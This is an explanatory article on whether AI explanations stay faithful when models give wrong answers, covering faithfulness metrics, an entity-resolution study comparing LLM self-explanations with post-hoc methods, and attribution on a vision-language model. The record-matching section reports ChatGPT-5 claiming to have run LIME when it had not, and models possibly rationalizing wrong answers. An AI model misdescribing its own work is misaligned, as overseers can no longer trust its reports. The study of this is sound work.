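# Whether explanations of AI models stay faithful when the model is wrong

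## What it means to explain a wrong answer faithfully

Interpretability research tries to work out why a machine-learning model produced a given output. Most of these models are neural networks with millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can read a reason directly from those numbers. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce explanations, such as a heatmap over a picture, a list of influential words, or a sentence from the model itself. People use these explanations to decide whether to act on an output and to find faults in a model. Sometimes the law requires them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that US lenders must give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. An explanation matters most when the output is wrong, but few studies have examined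 whether explanations are any good in those cases.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a simple wolf-or-husky classifier that would mistake huskies in snow for wolves. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow (or a light background at the bottom) and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

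Suppose someone offers three explanations of the classifier's "wolf" output. The first, "Because of the snow behind the animal", is true, though it shows that the classifier used a bad reason. The second, "Because of the long muzzle and the grey coat", would satisfy most people who know wolves, but it is false because neither feature affected the output. The third, "The pale eyes and curled tail mark a husky", is a decent reason for the right answer, so it cannot explain why the classifier answered "wolf".

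Correctness is whether the model's output is right, so a model that labels a husky "wolf" is incorrect. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what led the model to its output, whether or not that output is correct. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers repeatedly conflated faithfulness and plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility independently of whether the model is correct or the explanation is faithful.

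On these definitions, an explanation of a wrong answer can be faithful, because faithfulness depends on whether the explanation matches the model, not the facts about the dog. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* and add that such an explanation can show why the model erred. The snow explanation did this for the 27 graduate students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study, who saw ten of the classifier's outputs, two of them wrong. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The eight correct outputs came from the same snow rule, so a correct answer is not evidence that the model reached it for a good reason.

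An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who work with it would do better, because they would distrust the bad answers when they saw silly-looking explanations. Yet the highlights are random, so they don't show what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should use neither human judgements of the explanation nor gold labels (the answers that a dataset counts as correct), because wrong predictions should be as interpretable as right ones.

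### The kinds of explanation

Attribution scores parts of the input, or internal parts of the model, by how much they contributed to an output. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, cuts a picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and records the model's output on each altered picture. It then fits a short weighted sum to those outputs, giving more weight to pictures close to the original, and the patches with the largest coefficients form the explanation. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) masks the picture at random many times and scores each pixel by the model's average score over the masked pictures in which that pixel stays visible. When a standard classifier found a cow in a photograph of sheep, the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. LIME and RISE are both post-hoc methods, which means a separate procedure computes the explanation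 after the model has produced its output. They need only the model's responses to altered inputs, whereas other attribution methods read its internal values.

A concept-based explanation uses properties that people have names for, such as stripes or snow, instead of pixels or words. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) propose a method for producing such explanations in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*. An image classifier turns each picture into a long list of numbers, its feature vector. The method uses a second model, which links pictures with text, to find the direction in which the feature vector would have to move for the picture to fit a given phrase better. It then calculates how steeply the predicted class's score rises in that direction, and the phrases with the steepest rise become the explanation. For a picture of a brambling,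 a kind of finch, two older methods produced "birdseed" and "feeding on ground", which fit many birds, while the new one produced "orange mottled plumage". The method is limited by its list of candidate phrases, which two other AI models write when prompted with the class name. If "snow" is missing from the list for "wolf", the explanation can't include it.

A self-explanation is a language model's account of its own output, written when asked. It is easy to produce and reads well. It can also be numerical. Teofili and colleagues asked for scores for each part of the input, and a self-explanation of this kind can look just like an attribution even though no experiment produced the scores. Chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its final answer, is similar, but the answer may depend on it because the reasoning comes first.

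Researchers disagree about whether a model can report how it reached an answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) think genuine introspection is unlikely because the process that generates the explanation has no access to information about how the model produced the answer. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that, across 18 models, a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that self-explanations are not pure invention.

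### How to score an explanation

In the husky example, the true reason is known because the experimenters planted it. The true reason is usually unknown, so the measures test what should follow if an explanation is faithful. Let *s*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives, on input *x*, to the class it predicted for the original input. For the husky, *s* is always the probability of "wolf", even when the image is changed. Some studies use the probability of the gold label instead, which can change the result. Let *r* be the part of the input that the explanation picks out.

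| Measure | Computation | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | area under the curve of *s* while the top-ranked parts disappear in order | lower |
| Insertion | area under the curve of *s* while the top-ranked parts return in order | higher |
| Comprehensiveness | *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *r*) | higher |
| Sufficiency | *s*(*x*) − *s*(*r* alone) | lower |
| Counterfactual validity | proposed edits that flip the output ÷ all proposed edits | higher |
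| Simulatability gain | accuracy in predicting the model with the explanation − accuracy without it | higher |

Suppose the classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.15 without the snow and to only 0.85 with nothing but the snow. The snow explanation then has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.05, which are both good scores. Painting out the muzzle would barely change the probability, so the muzzle explanation would fail. These scores can be calculated without knowing what the animal is.

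Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion, and DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text models. DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings of the words, which provide a useful baseline. On movie reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was only 0.187, but that was about three times the 0.058 for random rankings. Removing parts of an input can itself mislead a model. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval patch of pixels on a blank canvas for a balloon, so they restore pixels to a blurred copy of the picture. Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

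Counterfactual validity applies to explanations that propose a change to the input, such as "with grass instead of snow, the output would be 'husky'". To measure it, researchers make the change, run the model again and count how often the output flips.

Simulatability is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested it in two ways. In forward simulation people study explained examples and then predict the model's outputs on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation they see an input, the output and an explanation, and predict what the model will do with an edited version of that input. Mayne and colleagues, who used language models as the predictors, divide the gain by the room for improvement:

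normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80% to 84% thus counts as 0.2. They found values between 0.11 and 0.37, so the self-explanations carried information. But depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the reader is a person or a language model. This case is demanding because an accurate explanation can still fail if the reader cannot use it.

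### The kinds of error

The simplest error is a misclassification, where the model outputs one label from a fixed list and the gold label is a different one. There is one output to explain, and every measure in the table applies.

A hallucination is a fluent output that is false or unsupported by the material the model was given. It is less clear what needs explaining in this case, since it could be a sentence, a name or a single word. The cause may also lie outside the input. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models still predicted a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word was removed from the text, presumably because of what they had learned in training. Deleting parts of the input cannot locate such a cause. It can at most show that the input was not the cause, which is still useful if the model's own explanation cites a passage from the input.

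A reasoning slip is a wrong step in a chain of thought, such as writing that 17 times 6 is 92. If the final answer is based on the 92, the written reasoning probably shows where the error came from. If the final answer is still correct, something other than the written steps must have produced it, so the chain of thought is unfaithful.

Some gold labels are wrong, so an analyst who sorts outputs by gold label will count some correct outputs as errors. These outputs pull the average faithfulness of the "wrong" group towards that of the "right" group and make any difference look smaller than it is.

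### Reasons to expect a difference, and reasons not to

One reason to expect worse explanations on errors is that errors cluster on unusual inputs. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, observe that models easily go wrong where training data is sparse, and that the measured faithfulness of an explanation method depends on the test data. Their example is an animal recognizer whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be acceptable in North America but not in Australia. One of their tests measures how often other inputs with the property cited in an explanation receive the same output. For a one-off error that share should be low, because most inputs with the property receive a different output. For the husky it would be close to 100%, since the model outputs "wolf" whenever there is snow. The argument from unusual inputs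 therefore applies to one-off errors much more than to systematic ones, which may be among the easiest outputs to explain.

Errors may also rest on weaker and more scattered evidence. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, looked for the smallest set of pixels that could reproduce a classifier's output on its own. They ran 15 image classifiers on 500 labelled photographs. The average set was larger for wrong outputs in all 15, though often only slightly. For the classifier with the widest relative gap, it covered 7.5% of the picture when the output was correct and 12.2% when it was wrong. For a more typical one of the better models, the figures were 9.8% and 11.1%. The classifiers were 80% to 90% accurate, so each comparison rests on only 50 to 100 errors. The larger sets are no less faithful, because every set reproduces the model's output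 by construction. But a method that limits explanations to a fixed size, such as five words or ten patches, will cover less of what drove a wrong output than of what drove a correct one.

Low confidence also distorts the scores. Comprehensiveness cannot exceed *s*(*x*), so its maximum is 0.95 for a prediction made at 0.95 and 0.40 for one made at 0.40. If a model is less sure of its wrong outputs, comprehensiveness and insertion will tend to look worse on errors even when the explanations are equally faithful. Deletion and sufficiency will tend to look better, because all the probabilities involved are smaller. Counterfactual validity should also look better on errors, since almost any edit flips a prediction that the model barely favors. The size of these distortions depends on how unsure the model is. In *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), most confidence values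 on handwritten digits lay between 0.9 and 1 across right and wrong outputs. Confidence and explanation size together still separated the two groups with 83% accuracy, so explanations of errors differed, at least in length.

Language models tend to justify their answers when they explain them. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model may produce a coherent but misleading rationale for a wrong or hallucinated output, and they cite studies in which people found such rationales persuasive. This problem could be worse when the answer is wrong, because a model can give the usual good reasons for an answer without knowing anything about its own workings. Those reasons have a fair chance of being the real ones if the answer is right, in which case the explanation is faithful by luck. A wrong answer is more likely to have been caused by something like snow, which nobody would offer as a justification.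 Teofili and colleagues raise another possibility, that hard inputs cause both the error and the muddled explanation. If so, the error itself doesn't make the explanation less faithful, and explanations of right and wrong answers should be equally faithful when the inputs are equally hard.

LIME and RISE might be expected to explain right and wrong answers equally faithfully, because neither uses the gold label. LIME takes the model, the input, a similarity measure, a number of samples and a length limit, and RISE takes even less. Both therefore treat "wolf" for a husky exactly as they treat "wolf" for a wolf. Faithfulness could still differ indirectly, through unusual inputs, low confidence or a model that behaves erratically around the input. (Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME's weighted sum may not be able to represent a model that is highly non-linear even close to the input.)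 A language model that explains itself does not have the gold label either, but its general knowledge of wolves and huskies can influence its explanation. A procedure that only masks pixels and records numbers has no such knowledge to draw on. Before seeing any data, it is therefore reasonable to expect a larger difference for self-explanations than for post-hoc methods.

### Why an average hides the answer

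Most evaluations report one mean score over a whole test set. If the model's accuracy is *a*, that mean is

overall score = *a* × (mean on correct outputs) + (1 − *a*) × (mean on incorrect outputs)

If a model is 95% accurate and an explanation method scores 0.80 on its correct outputs and 0.40 on its incorrect ones, the method's overall score is 0.78. A method that scores 0.78 on every output has the same overall score, so a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell that the first method's score halves on average when the model is wrong. Even if the first method scored zero on every error, its overall score would fall only to 0.76. The correctness gap, which is the mean score on correct outputs minus the mean on incorrect ones, measures this difference directly and is 0.40 here. For measures where lower is better, such as deletion, a negative gap means that explanations are worse on errors.

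The gap is harder to estimate for more accurate models because they make fewer errors to study. On a 1,000-item test, a model makes 50 errors at 95% accuracy and 10 at 99%. Mayne and colleagues similarly worry that faithfulness tests based on catching faulty reasoning become less informative as the faults become rare.

Simulatability has a similar problem. Someone who ignores the explanation and guesses the true label will predict a 95%-accurate model's output correctly 95% of the time, and will fail only on the model's errors, where an explanation was supposed to help. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced their test items between correct and incorrect model outputs, so that knowing the right answer gave no advantage in guessing the model's.

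## The record-matching study: self-explanations against post-hoc methods

Large databases often hold the same product, person or book twice under different wording. Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Teofili and colleagues gave three language models this task and scored their explanations separately for right and wrong answers. The task suits this split because every answer is yes or no, every pair of records has a gold label, and the input comes in named fields that an experimenter can blank out.

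### What the study did

The models were Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA 3.1-8B, a small model with open weights. Seven of the ten datasets are public benchmarks, with records of items such as beers, restaurants, cameras and watches. A separate language model wrote two more, about fictional books and fictional car parts, so that they could not have been in the tested models' training data. The tenth, FakER, is a stress test with 105 text fields in every record. The test sets ranged from 91 to 2,293 pairs of records.

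Each model gave its answer and explanation in one response. The explanation included an attribution, which scored every field or, in a second version, every word. It also included a counterfactual, an edited pair of records that was supposed to reverse the answer. Teofili and colleagues tried three prompting styles. The zero-shot prompt only described the task and the two kinds of explanation, while the chain-of-thought prompt also asked for intermediate reasoning. The third prompt added ten solved examples, five matches and five non-matches, each with its explanations. All three specified the format of the explanation but not the method, because the aim was to study the explanations models give when they aren't told how to produce them.

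To score an attribution, Teofili and colleagues removed the top 10% of fields or words, asked the model again, and repeated this for 20%, 33%, 50%, 70% and 90%. At each step they computed F1, a common accuracy measure for matching tasks:

F1 = 2*TP* ÷ (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Here *TP* is the number of true matches that the model labels as matches, *FP* the number of non-matches that it labels as matches, and *FN* the number of true matches that it misses. Non-matches that it labels correctly do not affect F1. An explanation method's score is the area under the curve of F1 against the share removed. Teofili and colleagues call this area "faithfulness", but "removal score" is a less confusing name because lower is better, as with the deletion score. For counterfactuals, they measured validity, where higher is better.

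### How CERTA, LEMON and ELLMER work

The main post-hoc method, CERTA, comes from *Effective Explanations for Entity Resolution Models* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2022). When a model has matched records *u* and *v*, CERTA looks for other records in *u*'s table that the model does not match with *v*. For a non-match, it looks for records that the model does match with *v*. It then copies values from one of these records into *u*, in different combinations of fields, and checks which combinations reverse the model's answer. A field's attribution score is the share of reversals in which that field was copied.

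In a worked example with three fields and four such records, copying fields reversed the answer 19 times. The name was among the copied fields in 15 of these reversals, so its score is 15/19, or 0.79. The price scores 11/19, or 0.58, even though copying it alone never reversed the answer. It was only copied alongside other fields that caused the reversal, so the order of CERTA's scores is more informative than their size. For its counterfactual, CERTA picks the smallest set of fields that reverses the answer most reliably. Copying the name alone reversed the answer with three of the four records, and copying the name and the description reversed it with all four.

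LEMON adapts LIME to pairs of records, masking or replacing fields instead of patches of a picture. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, *LEMON* (2021) evaluates explanations against the matcher's output, whether or not that output is correct. A third method, MINUN, produces only counterfactuals. It edits one record toward the other, word by word, and looks for the shortest series of edits that reverses the model's answer. All three methods use the model's answers and don't need the gold label.

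These methods query the model many times for every explanation, which is expensive with a large language model. ELLMER, the hybrid that Teofili and colleagues propose, starts with the model's self-explanations under all three prompts. It keeps the features that most often rank near the top (initially half of the fields, or five words) and lets CERTA, LEMON or MINUN alter only those. ELLMER used between a hundredth and a tenth of the tokens that the full post-hoc methods needed.

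Across right and wrong answers combined, the post-hoc methods did much better than the self-explanations. At the field level, the average removal score of the self-explanations ranged from 0.15 to 0.32, depending on the model and prompt. CERTA averaged 0.03 or 0.04 and LEMON 0.07 to 0.09. The ELLMER versions scored close to the methods they were built on.

### The split by correctness

Teofili and colleagues then computed the correctness gap for both measures. If explanations are worse for wrong predictions than for correct ones, the gap is negative for the removal score and positive for validity.

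| Explanations | Model | Gap in removal score | Gap in validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self, zero-shot | Claude | −0.471 | −0.117 |
| Self, chain of thought | Claude | −0.480 | +0.132 |
| Self, with ten examples | Claude | −0.090 | +0.107 |
| Self, all three prompts | ChatGPT-5, LLaMA | −0.05 to 0 | near 0 |
| CERTA and ELLMER | all three | near 0 | near 0 |

The first two gaps are very large compared with Claude's average scores. Its zero-shot average at the field level was 0.21. If Claude got one pair in ten wrong, that average and a gap of 0.47 would mean it scored roughly 0.16 on right answers and 0.63 on wrong ones. The ten examples cut the gap by four fifths but lowered the average only from 0.21 to 0.18, so someone comparing the averages would have missed most of the change.

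Explanations can be poor even when the gap is near zero. LLaMA's zero-shot explanations were about equally poor whether LLaMA was right or wrong, averaging 0.29 at the field level against CERTA's 0.04.

The validity results varied by model and prompt. With the zero-shot prompt, Claude's edits reversed its wrong answers 11.7 percentage points more often than its right ones, as one would expect if Claude was less confident in its wrong answers. With the other two prompts, its edits reversed wrong answers less often than right ones. ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA again showed little difference between the two.

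CERTA's validity gap is uninformative. CERTA returns only edits that reverse the model's answer, so its validity is 1 whether that answer is right or wrong. Teofili and colleagues (2022) left validity out of their comparisons for this reason, but the new study includes it. The gap is also uninformative for the version of ELLMER built on CERTA. LEMON and MINUN appear in the split between right and wrong answers only through the other version of ELLMER, so the evidence that LEMON explains errors as well as correct answers is indirect.

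### Measured against which answer?

F1 compares the model's answers after removal with a set of reference answers, which could be the gold labels or the model's original answers. These references differ only where the original answer was wrong, and there they are opposites, so the choice between them can give a good explanation a bad score.

In an example from the 2022 paper, two shops, Abt and Buy, both list a 19-inch Sony Bravia television. An older matching system called Ditto gave the pair a matching score of 0.002, wrongly classifying the records as a non-match. CERTA identified the description and name in Buy's record as the most influential fields. Copying those values into Abt's record raised the score to 0.99, so CERTA had evidently found the fields responsible for the error. Copying the fields identified by SHAP, another widely used attribution method, left the score at 0.002.

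Suppose that a language model makes the same mistake only because of Buy's description, and that the test removes fields instead of copying them. One explanation correctly ranks the description first, while another incorrectly ranks the price first.

| Field ranked first | Answer once it is removed | Score against the gold label | Score against the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description (the true cause) | match | 1 | 0 |
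| Price (irrelevant) | non-match | 0 | 1 |

Lower is better in both score columns. (With a single pair, the last column is scored with "non-match" as the answer to be recovered.) Measured against the model's own answer, the faithful explanation gets a perfect score and the unfaithful one gets the worst possible. Measured against the gold label, the scores are reversed, because removing the true cause of the error corrects it and raises F1, and a higher F1 counts against the explanation.

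The same thing happens with whole groups. Against gold labels, the group of correct answers starts with an F1 of 1, and the group of incorrect answers starts at 0 because the model found no true matches in it. Useless explanations, whose removals change nothing, leave the groups at 1 and 0, a gap of +1. Perfect explanations, whose first removal flips every answer, push them to 0 and 1, a gap of −1. Claude's −0.47 would then mean that removing the features Claude cited often corrected its mistakes, so Claude had correctly identified what misled it. If the reference was the model's own answer, the same number means that Claude's explanations of its errors mostly missed the cause.

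Teofili and colleagues do not state which reference they used, either in their paper or in the instructions they published with their code. They describe the height of the curve as "prediction performance", and the 2022 paper, which used the same measure, describes it as the F1 of the model. Both descriptions suggest gold labels, which researchers normally use to compute F1 when they report a model's accuracy. Repeating the split with each reference would resolve this.

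However, if gold labels caused Claude's gap, they should have caused an even larger one for CERTA, because CERTA's removals change answers almost at once and so should often have turned wrong answers into right ones. But CERTA and ELLMER had gaps near zero with all three models. This makes it more likely that the reference was the model's own answer and that Claude's explanations really were worse on errors.

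The argument is not conclusive, because F1 does not count correct non-matches. An F1 close to zero means that the model has almost stopped answering "match", which a language model might well do whenever the most informative fields are missing. Every missed match would then stay missed, every false match would become a correct non-match, and F1 would be near zero for right and wrong answers alike, whichever reference was used. The lack of a gap for CERTA could therefore be a floor effect. Claude's self-explanations leave more of the useful fields in place, so an artefact could still appear there.

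Counterfactual validity avoids this problem because it measures only whether the model's own answer changed. Claude's validity was lower on errors with two prompts and higher with one, by 11 to 13 points each time. If Claude's explanations of errors had been as bad as a removal gap of 0.47 suggests, one might have expected its zero-shot counterfactuals to fail on errors too. But counterfactuals are a different kind of explanation from attributions, and Teofili and colleagues found that the two often disagreed. In Claude's zero-shot explanations, the fields changed in the counterfactual carried only 43% of the attribution.

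ELLMER starts from the model's self-explanations, so if Claude's lists had left out the causes of its errors altogether, ELLMER should have shown some of the same gap, but it didn't. Perhaps Claude usually named the right fields near the top under at least one prompt but put them in the wrong order. However, ELLMER keeps half of the fields, so it would find many causes even from a poor list.

### Mixing easy and hard datasets

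A correctness gap can also appear when no explanation is worse on errors. Take two datasets of 100 pairs each. In dataset A every explanation scores 0.1, and the model gets 90 pairs right and 10 wrong. In dataset B every explanation scores 0.4, and the model gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Pooling the two gives:

mean on correct answers = (90 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.4) ÷ 140 ≈ 0.21

mean on incorrect answers = (10 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.4) ÷ 60 = 0.35

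The gap within each dataset is exactly zero, but the pooled gap is about −0.14 because most of the errors come from the dataset where all explanations are poor.

Teofili and colleagues do not state whether they pooled all pairs or computed a gap within each dataset and then averaged. The choice matters because the models' performance varied across the ten datasets. All three models had an F1 of 1 on Fodors-Zagats, the restaurant dataset, so it contributes no errors. LLaMA had an F1 of 0.62 on cameras and 0.59 on watches but about 0.9 on most of the other benchmarks.

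The scores for individual datasets limit how much of the gap mixing could explain. Claude's zero-shot removal scores at the field level ranged from 0.11 on Amazon-Google to 0.42 on FakER. If every answer had its dataset's average score, mixing could produce a gap of at most 0.31. At the word level the limit is 0.21. Mixing alone therefore cannot account for the gap of −0.471. The limit is higher for the chain-of-thought scores because of one outlier, 0.68 on Walmart-Amazon, where Claude was also unusually inaccurate. But Claude also made many errors on Amazon-Google, where its score was an excellent 0.09. Using one minus F1 as a crude error rate for each dataset, mixing would give a gap of only about −0.05.

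For LLaMA under the zero-shot prompt, the same crude calculation gives a gap of about −0.15, because its errors cluster on cameras and watches, where its explanations were worse (0.55 and 0.49, against 0.05 to 0.14 on the five older benchmarks). Yet the reported gap is no larger than 0.05. Either Teofili and colleagues did not simply pool field-level scores, or within some datasets, LLaMA's explanations were better when its answer was wrong.

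F1 also creates a mixing problem, because its value depends on how many true matches a group contains. If a model answers "match" to everything once its input is stripped down, its F1 against gold labels is 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of true matches. This gives 0.18 for a group with 10% true matches and 0.67 for a group with 50%. If most of a model's errors are missed matches and most of its correct answers are non-matches, the errors and the correct answers can get very different removal scores even when their explanations are equally good. Reporting matches and non-matches separately would show whether this happened.

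### Why Claude's explanations might be worse on errors

Teofili and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the gap, if it is real. The models may be rationalizing, which means making up reasons after settling on an answer. Or, as already mentioned, hard inputs may cause both the error and the muddled explanation.

Difficulty is a plausible cause but leaves a lot unexplained. Hard pairs should also have hurt the explanations of ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA, but those got little or no worse. Ten solved examples removed most of Claude's gap, even though they don't make a pair of records any less confusing. The examples may have changed which pairs Claude got wrong, however, since it gave the answer and the explanation in one response. Comparing right and wrong answers to equally hard pairs would directly test whether difficulty is the cause. Teofili and colleagues think the examples tied Claude's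 explanations more closely to the input. The examples may also have given Claude a fixed pattern for scoring fields, which it then followed whether or not its answer was right.

When the prompting style changed, Claude's new ranking of fields correlated only weakly with its old one, at 0.31 to 0.37 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none. For ChatGPT-5, the correlation was 0.61 to 0.66. Claude's sensitivity to prompting is consistent with a gap that depends on the prompt.

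In the preprint of the study, Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had arrived at their scores, collecting 20 replies from each, ten about books and ten about car parts. Claude's replies consistently described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME but said it had not run LIME itself. Under this rule, a field got a positive score if the two records disagreed on it and a negative score if they agreed, and the size of the score depended on how much that kind of field usually matters. Most of ChatGPT-5's replies claimed that it had run LIME in full and quoted the method's formulas, though several described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders" or as the result of a simple rule. LLaMA's replies named different methods from one record to the next, including word similarity, shared words and setting everything to zero.

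Teofili and colleagues conclude that none of the models ran a real attribution procedure, and that this is a root cause of the unreliable scores. The conclusion is reasonable for ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA, whose accounts were self-contradictory. But it does not explain the correctness gap, which was by far the largest for Claude, the model with the most consistent and candid account, and almost absent for LLaMA, the model with the least coherent one.

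These replies are also self-explanations, so they need checking too. In a true match, the fields that disagree are evidence against a match. If Claude followed its rule and ranked those fields first, removing them should have made the records look even more alike, so Claude should have kept answering "match" and F1 should have stayed high. But Claude's zero-shot removal score was 0.16 on car parts and 0.36 on books, so many of its "match" answers disappeared. Either Claude did not follow the rule it described, or it tends to answer "no" when fields are missing, which could also have hidden a gap for CERTA.

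## Attribution on visual questions answered rightly and wrongly

In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared eight attribution methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. On three benchmarks, they scored the methods separately for right and wrong answers. MMStar has 1,500 questions chosen so that the text alone should not be enough to answer them. MathVista has 1,000 on geometry, charts and other visual mathematics, and MMMU has 900 at college level from 30 subjects. The model reasoned step by step before each answer, and Yuan and colleagues then fixed the response so that every method explained the same text. Their scores use the likelihood of that response and never the gold label, which avoids the ambiguity in the record-matching study.

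### How the methods assign credit

The methods rank patches of the picture and tokens of the question. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. AttnLRP, which Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) introduced, starts from the score of an output token and passes it back through the network as credit, layer by layer. It divides each unit's credit among the unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays nearly constant on the way back to the picture and question. For example, if two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with 8 points of credit, they get 6 and 2. Where the network multiplies two quantities, as in its attention layers, each gets half the credit.

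*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this halving can make explanations depend on irrelevant details, so two networks that always give the same output can get different explanations. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4, the three numbers get 6, 6 and 12 points. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6.

VTRACE, Yuan and colleagues' own method, measures how strongly each token contributed to the model's internal update at each later token, after subtracting the average contribution of its kind (image or text). It then adds up the contributions along all paths from the input to the response. For example, if a patch has a direct weight of 0.1 on the answer and 0.5 on the written word "badge", which has a weight of 0.4 on the answer, the patch gets 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. In a picture of an officer, direct attribution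 ranked the patch with the cap 164th out of 176, and adding up all paths moved it to 2nd.

In its last step, VTRACE rescales the image scores against the text scores, using the drop in likelihood when the whole image, the whole question or both are masked. This step doesn't change the ranking of the image patches.

### How the scores work

For the deletion score, Yuan and colleagues blurred the patches in up to 20 steps, starting with the highest-ranked. For the insertion score, they started with a fully blurred picture and restored the patches in the same order. After each step they computed the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its original response, and rescaled the result:

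rescaled score = (likelihood now − likelihood fully blurred) ÷ (likelihood unblurred − likelihood fully blurred)

They also made each curve move only in one direction by keeping the lowest value so far for deletion and the highest so far for insertion.

Suppose that blurring the whole picture lowers the model's probability for a correct answer from 0.80 to 0.40, and for a wrong answer from 0.80 to 0.70. Both rescaled curves run from 1 to 0, so they can differ only in between. The rescaling therefore removes most of the distortion that low confidence causes in other scores, and a wrong answer can't get a worse deletion score merely because the picture affects it less overall.

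### The split by correctness

When only image patches were blurred, deletion scores were worse for wrong answers than for right ones, for all eight methods on all three benchmarks. The correctness gaps ranged from −0.017 to −0.089. The table shows three of the methods, including ReAGent, which repeatedly replaces parts of the input and measures how the output changes. Lower scores are better for deletion, and higher scores for insertion.

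| Benchmark | Method | Deletion, right → wrong | Insertion, right → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | VTRACE | 0.344 → 0.374 | 0.603 → 0.591 |
| MMStar | AttnLRP | 0.380 → 0.397 | 0.560 → 0.572 |
| MMStar | ReAGent | 0.453 → 0.471 | 0.499 → 0.525 |
| MathVista | VTRACE | 0.297 → 0.373 | 0.663 → 0.655 |
| MathVista | AttnLRP | 0.348 → 0.405 | 0.597 → 0.611 |
| MathVista | ReAGent | 0.440 → 0.483 | 0.496 → 0.523 |
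| MMMU | VTRACE | 0.359 → 0.448 | 0.666 → 0.661 |
| MMMU | AttnLRP | 0.403 → 0.470 | 0.607 → 0.627 |
| MMMU | ReAGent | 0.470 → 0.522 | 0.533 → 0.575 |

Insertion scores did not follow the same pattern. VTRACE's scores were nearly the same on right and wrong answers, and across all methods and benchmarks, insertion was better on wrong answers in 17 of 24 comparisons.

The 24 comparisons are not independent, because all eight methods explained the same responses. Yuan and colleagues give neither confidence intervals nor the number of errors, but their overall scores imply the error rates. On MathVista, VTRACE's overall deletion score was 0.311, which is 18% of the way from its score on right answers (0.297) to its score on wrong ones (0.373), so about 18% of the answers must have been wrong. The same calculation gives roughly a quarter for MMStar and slightly less for MMMU. If they scored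 every question, each benchmark contributed between about 175 and 380 errors. That should be enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for a gap of 0.08, though perhaps not for one of 0.02.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that VTRACE's gains come from the attribution method, not from answer correctness. This holds for its rank, since VTRACE scored best of the eight methods on both right and wrong answers. But the best method can still explain wrong answers less well than right ones. On MathVista and MMMU, VTRACE's deletion scores on wrong answers were worse than those of FlashTrace, another of the eight, on right answers (0.345 and 0.400). VTRACE's lead over the next-best method also shrank, from about 0.04 on right answers to about 0.02 on wrong ones.

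The results change when question tokens are removed along with image patches. VTRACE's deletion score was 0.181 on right answers and 0.177 on wrong ones on MMStar, 0.174 and 0.194 on MathVista, and 0.159 and 0.156 on MMMU. AttnLRP did better on wrong answers on all three benchmarks, by 0.010 to 0.023 on deletion and 0.030 to 0.064 on insertion. Across all methods, deletion was better on wrong answers in 21 of 24 comparisons. Taken alone, these joint scores suggest that attributions are, if anything, slightly more faithful when the model is wrong.

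### Worse rankings or overlapping evidence

The image-only gap could mean that the methods rank patches less faithfully when the model is wrong, or only that wrong answers depend less on any particular part of the picture. If several patches support a response equally well, blurring one of them barely lowers the response's score, and restoring one recovers almost all of it. Both curves then stay high, so deletion looks worse and insertion looks better, even if the ranking is perfect.

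The example below uses a picture with four patches, A to D, of which C and D are irrelevant. For the right answer, A and B each contribute half of the rescaled score. The two wrong answers illustrate the competing explanations.

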